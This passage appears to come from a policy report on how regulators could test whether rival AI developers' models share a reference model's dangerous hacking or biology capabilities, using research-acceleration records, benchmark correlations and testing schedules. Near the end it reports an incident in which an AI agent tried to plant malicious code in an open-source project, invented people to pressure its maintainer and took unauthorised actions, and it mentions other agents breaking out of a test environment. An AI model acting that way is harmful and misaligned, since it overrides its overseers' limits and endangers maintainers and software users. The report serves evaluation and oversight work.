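Whether a company meets the threshold also depends on its past rate of progress. Suppose two companies both now make an 81-fold gain each year. If the first used to make a 9-fold gain, it has accelerated by a factor of 2 and meets the threshold. If the second used to make a 20-fold gain, it has accelerated by a factor of only about 1.5 and does not, although its models are improving just as fast. A safety rule that treated these companies differently would be hard to defend. A regulator might do better to set a fixed rate of progress for everyone, but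 it would then have to compare measurements from different companies, and METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

A company could meet the threshold by the second route even if its own model is weak. Anthropic's wording requires that research or engineering be automated, but not that the company built the AI doing the work. If a developer sped up its research with a model bought from a competitor, testing the developer's own model would not reveal this.

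The replacement route looks easier to test, since it concerns what models can do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to meeting this standard. But the standard also varies between companies, because it depends on how many researchers a company has, how good they are and what it costs to run the model in their place. A model might be able to replace a small team doing routine work but not Anthropic's researchers.

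Testing only released models can also give the wrong rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### The records a regulator would need

A regulator investigating a rival would need records like the ones METR used, from both before and after the acceleration.

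| Record | What it helps establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for every internal model, with the date most staff could first use it | How fast the company's models are improving | The tests cover mostly well-specified tasks, and the best models are nearing the top scores |
| The same scores for at least three generations before AI contributed much | The company's baseline | Older models may not have taken the same tests |
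| Computing power used for training and experiments | Whether more chips explain the acceleration | It does not show how well the company used them |
| Staff numbers and roles | Whether hiring explains it | One excellent researcher may matter more than twenty new ones |
| Records of AI use for each kind of research task | How much automation contributed | Heavy use does not prove a large contribution |
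| Internal forecasts | Whether the company expects a doubling | The company can forecast cautiously or not at all |

Forecasts are the hardest to use fairly. Anthropic met its threshold because it expected faster progress, so a rival moving equally fast could stay below the threshold by predicting less progress. The regulator would have to make its own forecast for every company, using the same kinds of records.

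Working out the cause of any acceleration would also be difficult. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Any company that adopted that technique could have sped up without automating its research. A regulator would need to know when each company adopted such techniques, as well as how much its staff used AI.

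Staff surveys have not worked well as an alternative, though they seem easy to run. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji in informal polls in October, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

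Records of output are more objective but still need interpreting. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. AI models can easily write long code, so a regulator would have to check his assumption at each company.

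A shared list of tasks would make the records easier to compare. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates for AI in general, but a regulator could have each company fill in the same list from its own logs and then check a sample.

### What direct tests have found

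Researchers have tested directly whether models can do AI research. *Beyond Final Scores* ranked models from three developers on 36 AI research and development tasks, but a ranking does not show how fast each developer is improving its models.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In their account of the work, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues argue that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Models do much better on those tasks, so the tests can make full automation look closer than it is.

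Tests with checkable answers are also becoming less informative. METR reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Once two rivals' models both solve nearly every task, the tester needs longer or more open-ended tasks. These cost more to run. An expert may also have to judge each result, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and experts can disagree.

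### Do these results fit Anthropic's finding?

A model that can't carry out open-ended research on its own can still speed up the people who do. Anthropic's second route requires only that kind of help. Consistent with the direct tests, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. However, Anthropic's researchers, who were working with unreleased internal models, described early "signs of life".

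It is harder to explain how the help could be large enough. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles overall progress, it must speed up researchers' work by much more, because computing power also contributes to progress. Suppose computing power and better algorithms contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms must then improve $2a-1$ times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, as Cotra assumes, AI must multiply the labour by

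$$(2a-1)^2.$$

That is a factor of 9 for an acceleration of 2. Cotra suggests the true figure may now be about 10, because each further improvement is harder to find. For an acceleration of 1.4, which METR estimated when it included other developers' models, the factor is only about 3.2.

Even if AI did everything else instantly, a ninefold speed-up would be possible only if the work that AI can't help with had taken up no more than a ninth of researchers' time. Choosing promising ideas and judging whether results are sound probably took more than that, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced no result that the original researchers accepted. Anthropic's newer models may be better at this part of the work, or running many more experiments may make up for weaker judgement. The true acceleration may also be below 2. A factor of 3.2 would leave almost a third of researchers'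 old working time for tasks that AI can't do, which fits the direct tests better.

A regulator would still have a strong reason to ask for a rival company's records if the company's model scored high on a direct test, for example by inventing a training method as good as the best human one without having seen it. A low score would not clear the company, because its staff could still be using the model to speed up their own research.

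## Can a rival's dangerous capability be inferred from its general ability?

A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming and science too. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, which test skills like these, are available for almost every model on sale without special access. If dangerous abilities rise along with these skills, a regulator could guess which rival models share the reference model's dangerous capability without fully testing each one.

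A lab could estimate a rival model's dangerous capability from older models that have both a general ability score and a result on the dangerous task. It would measure how the two are related, then use the new model's general score to predict its result on the dangerous task, with a margin of error. The prediction is less reliable when the two are only weakly related, and it fails if the rival trained its model in an unusual way.

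### How CAISI combines many tests into one score

CAISI already produces a general score of this kind. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of exam results. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model's chance of success is

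$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and only the gap between their scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ matters:

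$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}.$$

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), DeepSeek's odds are 2.33 / 14.1, or 0.165, which is a success rate of about 14%. Each score has a margin of error of about 28 points, so the plausible range for DeepSeek's success rate is roughly 12% to 17%.

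### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
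|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
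| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. Compared with Opus 4.6, DeepSeek did worst on three tests that its own report had left out. One, PortBench, is CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, and a second, ARC-AGI-2, is only partly public. Private tests keep the answers out of training data, but a developer could fairly object that it can't check them for faults. CAISI reports that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to make sure it was running the model properly.

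That answers a charge of picking tests to make DeepSeek look bad, but it leaves open how much each test should count. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 alone counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) listed no abstract reasoning test. Neither choice is unreasonable, but a regulator that used the overall score to impose requirements on a developer would have to justify the weights.

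The table also shows a problem with using a single score. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek, so by CAISI's formula its odds of solving any given task should be about three times DeepSeek's. Yet DeepSeek scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks. Luck may explain some of this, since the mathematics tests have only 30 to 58 problems each, but the pattern looks more like two models with different strengths.

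A regulator can't use DeepSeek's hacking score to test whether the general score predicts hacking ability. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used item response theory to estimate the results of the rest, so the hacking score partly depends on the method the regulator would want to check.

A further weakness is that CAISI used only 35 models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that item response theory estimates the properties of individual questions poorly when only about 30 test takers have answered them. Such errors should matter less for a model's overall score, which averages over hundreds of tasks, than for a prediction about one dangerous task, which depends directly on that task's estimated difficulty.

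### How closely abilities rise together

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A correlation of 0.68 isn't much use for predicting one model's result. If it behaves like an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score in one field reduces the typical error in guessing its score in another by only about a quarter.

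Averaging many tests works better. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using the 96 model versions with scores on all of them. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The two figures are not fully independent, because both come from the same leaderboard, run by Artificial Analysis.

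Zhu describes earlier studies that found the same pattern. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three main abilities in 29 models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on 12 tests across 591 models, and a general factor that rose with model size.

Epoch AI built its general index on this regularity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, much as CAISI does. The index has some success in tracking other organizations' measurements. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests.

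The most useful part of Zhu's study for a regulator is a prediction test. For each of four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the usual distance between a model's score and the average. Allowing for several abilities instead of one raised the share explained only slightly, to 81%.

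These figures overstate how well the method works, because much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the general factor.

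A regulator deciding whether to extend a pause mostly wants to compare models of about the same age. If their general scores are spread half as widely as those in Zhu's sample, and the errors stay the same size, the share of the variation that general ability explains falls from 77% to about 46%. It would be even lower for rivals with nearly equal general scores.

### Why the scores move together

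The correlation could have two causes, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". If it is deep, models have one underlying ability, and improving that ability makes a model better at everything. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each.

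Benchmark scores look much the same under the deep and contingent explanations, but the two differ in what they imply about dangerous capabilities. If the deep explanation is right, a rival model can hardly match the reference model in general ability without also matching it at hacking. Under the contingent explanation, a rival could match it in general ability but fall short at hacking if the rival's developer never worked on the skills that hacking needs.

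AISI views hacking ability as a by-product of general progress, which suggests a more fundamental link between the two. The near-simultaneous jumps in hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 fit that view, but Anthropic and OpenAI may instead have both happened to invest heavily in programming agents.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After it removed the general dimension from its data, a weaker second dimension remained. Models that scored high on it did well at long tasks with tools but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and that this work didn't fully carry over to mathematics. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant. The general dimension accounted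 for just half the variation, perhaps because Epoch AI's data included vision tests and more varied tasks than Zhu's.

### Models that match in general and differ at hacking

CAISI's own evaluations contain several pairs of models that would have misled a regulator relying on the wrong benchmark.

| Models compared | Benchmark outside hacking | Hacking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge): 89.3 and 89.8 | Cybench: 40.0 and 73.5 |
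| Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4 | GPQA (science): 83.8 and 78.8 | CVE-Bench: 50.5 and 66.7 |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview | GPQA-Diamond (science): 91.4 and 92.9 | ExploitBench: 21.4 and 57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Verified (programming): 87.1 and 81.0 | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 48.4 and 70.5 |

The first two rows come from CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. The model was close to GPT-5 on knowledge and science and slightly ahead on one mathematics test, but it solved far fewer of the hacking tasks. A few months earlier, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, had similarly reported that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American models most in hacking and software engineering.

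Some of these mismatches are due to easy tests. When two models both score about 90% on a knowledge exam, the exam may be too easy to separate them, and an index that relied on harder tasks would do better. Easy tests can't explain the last row, where Opus 4.8 was the better of two leading American models at repairing software but much worse at capture-the-flag tasks. The two models did not both score near the maximum on either test.

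A model's general score can also understate its hacking ability. CAISI calculates hacking ability separately from overall ability, and it found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (from December 2025) overall but Opus 4.6 (from February 2026) at hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's general ranking but only five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. A regulator that inferred hacking ability from the general ranking would have underestimated the danger of both models.

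A model's score on one hacking test doesn't reliably predict even its score on another. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of AISI's short tasks but worse on The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, and results on the other ranges were broadly the same. AISI warned that its study covered only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". A regulator could not, for instance, use GLM-5.2's four-month lag in hacking to estimate its lag in biology.

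*Distillation*, or training a model on another model's outputs, could also cause this kind of mismatch. The Decoder suggested it may have done so in Kimi K3. A general score could then overstate the danger of a model that had learned from a rival whose filters blocked hacking requests.

### Filtered training data

Developers can also make a model less capable of harm than its general ability would suggest, by removing dangerous material from its training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic, where researchers used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to the score from random guessing, while the models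 kept their useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported a similar result for filtering biology. General ability was unaffected, but the models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

An October 2026 study by AISI and academic researchers, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues), measured how the gap changes as models grow. The researchers trained models that predict the properties of proteins, with and without viral proteins in the data. For non-viral proteins, filtering made so little difference to the models' basic predictions that the two versions passed an equivalence test.

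The researchers then compared how well small and large models predicted the effects of mutations. On non-viral proteins, greater size improved the filtered models 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins, it improved them only 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. A general score would therefore have overstated the filtered models' ability with viruses, and by more for larger models. These are small, specialised models, not chatbots, but Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in language models.

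Further training on relevant data easily restored the missing ability. Filtering therefore offers much less protection in a rival's open-weight model, which anyone can retrain, than in a closed one whose developer controls access. If a regulator finds a filtered open-weight model harmless, that finding applies only to the version it tested.

Judging a closed model by its general ability would be unfair to a careful developer. A company that had paid to remove hazardous biology from its training data would have the same general score as one that hadn't, so it would fall under the same pause and have less reason to filter next time. At the least, a regulator using general scores should ask each developer what it filtered and let it show with a direct test that the filtering worked.

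A ranking of rivals by general ability would miss specialised models such as protein models, which have no meaningful score in mathematics or programming. Maiwald and colleagues warn that some of these models could be misused in ways that matter for biosecurity.

### The EU's test of similarity

European rules already allow one kind of inference from a model's scores. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. Siméon Campos gives an example in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. If a company releases three sizes of one model, shows that the largest is safe, and protects the smaller two in similar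 ways, it has little left to do for those two.

To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause severe harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The two models must also have no known differences, such as in capabilities or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. In addition, the developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, which the Code doesn't quantify.

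Requiring *all* the scores to be no higher is sensible because models' abilities are uneven, and a low mathematics score could offset a high hacking score in an average. The requirement will also often lead to full assessments that turn out to be unnecessary. Kimi K2 Thinking was worse than Claude Opus 4 on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, but it could not have qualified by comparison with Opus 4 because it was better at science and mathematics.

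A company would find it hard to apply the rule using a competitor's model as the reference. The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code assumes it has this for its own models and for any others where it has all the information a full assessment needs, including the model's parameters. Competitors almost never have that information about each other's models. GLM-5.2 scored below GPT-5.5 on all nine benchmarks that CAISI reported, but its developer, Z.ai, could not rely on this because it lacks sufficient visibility into GPT-5.5. The AI Office is better placed to make the comparison because it can ask for access to both models.

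A model can also meet the first condition for serving as a reference model without completing the Code's own risk assessment, if it was on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, meets this condition despite Anthropic's precautionary finding about biological weapons. A regulator could still object, because the Code excludes a model if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but the release date alone is poor evidence of safety. If a reference model later loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

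The rule also lets a developer infer only that a weaker model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. After a trigger finding, the regulator's reference model is dangerous, so lower scores don't show that a rival is harmless. The rival could be weaker than Astra on every benchmark and still be able to break into well-protected networks. To clear it by comparison, the regulator would need a second reference model that had been fully tested and found to be below the threshold.

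### Choosing whom to test

General ability predicts dangerous capability well enough to decide which rivals to test first. Suppose the prediction errors are as large as those in Zhu's study and follow a bell curve. A rival predicted to score exactly at the threshold then has a 50% chance of being over it. A rival predicted to fall 0.6 standard deviations short still has a 10% chance, and one predicted to fall about 1.1 short has a 1% chance.

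If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly binding its developer, clearing is the better choice only when the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is below 10%. Many rivals of about the same age as the reference model would be above that threshold, so a general score could not clear them. The errors are probably larger for dangerous capabilities, since Zhu predicted scores on professional tasks, not on hacking or biology. A regulator should measure the errors for the capability it cares about, including by testing a few low-scoring rivals to see how often they have it.

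General scores are also weak grounds for imposing long-term obligations on a rival. They may justify presuming for a short time that a model with scores similar to the reference model's shares its dangerous capability. But the developer might have filtered its training data or focused on other capabilities, and only a direct test would show whether the model has the dangerous one.

Inferring dangerous capability from general ability is safest when a rival is far behind. A regulator could test a general-purpose model last, or skip it, if it is several generations older than the reference model and nobody has retrained it for the dangerous task. For other models, the regulator would do better to start with a short test in the relevant field than to add more general benchmarks. Short hacking tasks would have immediately revealed Kimi K2 Thinking's weakness at hacking, which was not apparent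 from its knowledge and mathematics scores.

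## How long would it take to test every rival?

A tester can run a set of short hacking tasks on a rival's model in a few days. A laboratory trial to test whether the model helps novices takes months, and the rival may release several newer models before the trial ends. A regulator comparing every rival with the reference model has to finish before the rivals replace the models it tested.

### How long each stage takes

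AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three planned tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including time for staff to check the results and write a report. Standard testing takes one to two weeks, while staff adapt prompts and tools to the model and look closely at individual successes and failures. The top tier adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants, and can take several weeks. AISI moves to a slower tier only when a quicker one produces a concerning or surprising result. It called the tiers its "ideal end state", so the durations are closer to targets than to records of past tests.

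Other cases fill in some of the remaining stages.

| Stage | Documented duration |
|---|---|
| Access agreement | Rarely published |
| Secure set-up | Rarely published |
| Automated tests | A few days |
| Long agent runs | A median of 15 to 43 hours for one successful run on the Zero Energy range, depending on the model |
| Transcript review | Hours to days for 122 runs |
| Expert red-teaming | Part of a 1–2 week test in a limited form, several weeks in full |
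| Human trials | Two months for one set of written tasks; eight weeks in a laboratory, then about six months to publication |
| Report and developer's reply | One week from the end of METR's work at Anthropic to publication |

The quickest public comparison of rivals took one week from Kimi K3's release. It was a preliminary assessment by CAISI and AISI, who had run only selected hacking tests, and they updated it about three weeks later, on 12 August. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But AISI had received that model before its release, so the six days don't show how long the testing took.

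At the pace of its eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, METR's team would need more than a year to investigate five rivals one after another.

Testers may not get the time they want. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said that developers now gave them days with a model instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. The cap matters a lot for long attacks. Suppose a comparison needs 260 runs and each takes 43 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The runs would take about two days if the tester could start them all at once, but more than three weeks if the developer allowed only 20 at a time.

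The US executive order of June 2026 asks for 30 days of access, down from 90 according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026). That is enough time for automated tests and some expert work. However, the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), so a developer doesn't have to wait for the results. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). In October the administration still had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models the 30 days applied to (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

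Human trials are far too slow for a window of this length. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Written tasks can also be slow. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten of the participants worked through their tasks over two months.

### How fast the models change

The median time between frontier releases at a leading lab fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026, according to a tracker that R&D World cites. Some of those releases are small updates, so the number of releases does not measure how much the models improved.

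One way to measure the improvement is by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated chance of success. Length here means the time a skilled person would need; the model may take more or less. AISI uses an 80% chance. In its set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed four times in five on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes (AISI).

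If horizons double every $d$ months, then after $t$ months a horizon that started at $H_0$ has grown to

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time for hacking was $d = 4.7$ months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted. METR's estimate for mostly software tasks, measured at a 50% chance of success, was about 3.6 months in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At METR's rate, horizons grow by about 5% during a one-week test and 25% during a five-week test, and they more than triple in half a year.

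The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters less when a regulator compares two models on the same tasks, because it shifts both horizons in the same direction.

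The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

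### An illustrative schedule for five rivals

The schedule below is illustrative and assumes that the tests already exist, the developers cooperate and one team works on each rival. The durations for access, recruitment and the developers' replies are guesses, and the others are consistent with the documented cases.

| Stage | Cyber finding | Biology finding |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement and secure set-up | 1 week | 1 week |
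| Automated tests and agent runs | 1 week | 1 week |
| Transcript review and expert red-teaming | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Recruiting for a laboratory trial | None | 8 weeks |
| Laboratory work | None | 8 weeks |
| Analysis, report and developer's reply | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| **One rival** | **5 weeks** | **26 weeks** |
| **Five rivals in parallel** | **5 weeks** | **26 weeks** |
| **Five rivals in sequence** | **25 weeks** | **130 weeks** |

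With two teams, the cyber tests would take 15 weeks, because the fifth rival needs a third round.

Testing rivals in parallel is realistic for cyber-attack. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges in a single exercise (AISI's *Incident Report*). For biology, the main obstacle is the number of participants. A single trial of five rivals would need seven groups: one with only the internet, one with the reference model and one for each rival. At the earlier estimate of 255 people per group, that is 1,785 people, nearly twelve times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Five separate trials would need 3,825 people, because each would repeat the internet-only and reference groups. If a regulator runs any trial, it should therefore run a single shared one, and start only when the slowest developer has provided access.

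### Which results would arrive too late

Suppose each rival releases a model every 49 days and the regulator starts testing at a random point in that cycle. The chance that a given rival releases a newer model during a five-week test is 35/49, or 71%. If the regulator tests all five rivals in parallel, it should expect three or four of them to have released a newer model by the time it reports. If it tests them in sequence and reports at the end, the first rival will probably have released three or four models since its test began. Every rival in the biology trial will probably also have released three or four models since its test began.

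A result showing that a model has the capability stays valid as time passes. If a rival's model broke into the range in week two, it can still do so in week five, and its successor very probably can too. Results below the threshold do expire, so to remain useful, a clearance from a five-week test should hold until the rival's next release, say 49 days after the report. Over the 12 weeks from the start of the test to that release, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 at METR's rate. A rival whose horizon is more than 59% of the threshold could therefore cross it before the regulator has a new model to test.

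Even that margin may be too small, because models don't improve smoothly. In one release, OpenAI went from well behind Mythos Preview (with GPT-5.4) to roughly level with it (with GPT-5.5). The calculation also applies only to hacking and software. Neither doubling time measures how fast models are getting better at helping novices in a laboratory.

The remedy that takes the least work is to retest each new release with the automated tests, which take days, and repeat the slow work only if the scores have risen. A biology trial could also help over a longer period. If researchers run such trials separately from release schedules, as METR recommends, a trial that finishes too late to judge the models it tested can still show how much to trust later models' exam scores.

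### What makes testing faster

Writing the tests beforehand saves the most time. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range. If a regulator began building a similar range only after a trigger finding, the parallel cyber schedule would grow from five weeks to about six months. AISI designs and reviews its tests, and even drafts the report, before it receives the model (AISI). This also protects a comparison of rivals from a charge of bias, because the testers commit to their methods before they see anyone's scores.

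Standing access agreements save less time, but they could bring testing within the available window. The illustrative cyber test takes 35 days, and the executive order allows 30. Standing agreements would remove the first week, shortening the test to 28 days.

Testers could also start before the model is finished. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier models that resemble the final one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a model can already do harm at that stage (Axios). But results from an early version can mislead. The second version of Mythos Preview, for example, performed much better on AISI's ranges than the first.

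Early stopping cuts the number of runs. AISI's early-stopping tool, optstop, saved more than half of the planned runs in trials on public benchmarks. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method, which applies the stopping rule to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks.

Stopping early may save a regulator more money than time. If all the runs start at once, it doesn't end the test much sooner. It saves the most time when a developer's usage cap forces the tester to work in batches. In the example of 260 runs with 20 at a time, a rival that is far behind might need only the first batch, which would take two days instead of three weeks.

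Stopping early is riskiest when a model hardly ever succeeds, because one rare success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1% (AISI). A very cheap model that succeeds once in 240 attempts falls in this range and could still be useful to an attacker. AISI also lets evaluators run the tool in a "shadow mode", which records where it would have stopped while the full test continues. A regulator could do this with the reference model first, then use the same stopping rule for the rivals.

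### What makes testing slower

The cost of ordinary runs shouldn't hold up a government. A group that maintains a public leaderboard for AI agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models, or less than $2 a run (Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026)). New material for hard tests can cost far more. One testing company told Axios that a client wanted a hacking test built on unpublished flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. The Russian and North Korean governments also bid for these flaws. A private test with 41 flaws, as many as ExploitBench has, would cost $2 million to $4 million for the flaws alone.

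Skilled people are harder to find, especially those who can organise laboratory trials, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial). Capacity also differs greatly between governments. Britain has put £360 million behind AISI (The Star), whereas CAISI and the EU's evaluation unit are small. Running five teams in parallel seems feasible for AISI, though it has other work to do, but much less feasible for CAISI.

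Security problems also began to delay testing in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and had invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI reviewed all 122 runs in the exercise and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents earlier that month, they had not broken out of the test environment.

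AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It also halted all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It then began adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution. On 1 October, nine weeks after the incident, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work (AISI).

Parallel testing is more vulnerable to this kind of interruption, because one agent's behaviour can halt the tests of every rival on the same system. Repairing the system can also make the rivals' results incomparable. If a regulator tests two rivals with open internet access, then removes that access for the other three, those three have fewer tools. The regulator would have to retest the first two, and the reference model, under the new controls.

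### What to do while the tests run

Until the results arrive, a regulator can restrict every rival, no rival, or only those closest to the reference model. A restricted model can still be used. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox (R&D World). A rule that held rivals to the same terms would keep most attackers from using their models while leaving the models available to defenders.

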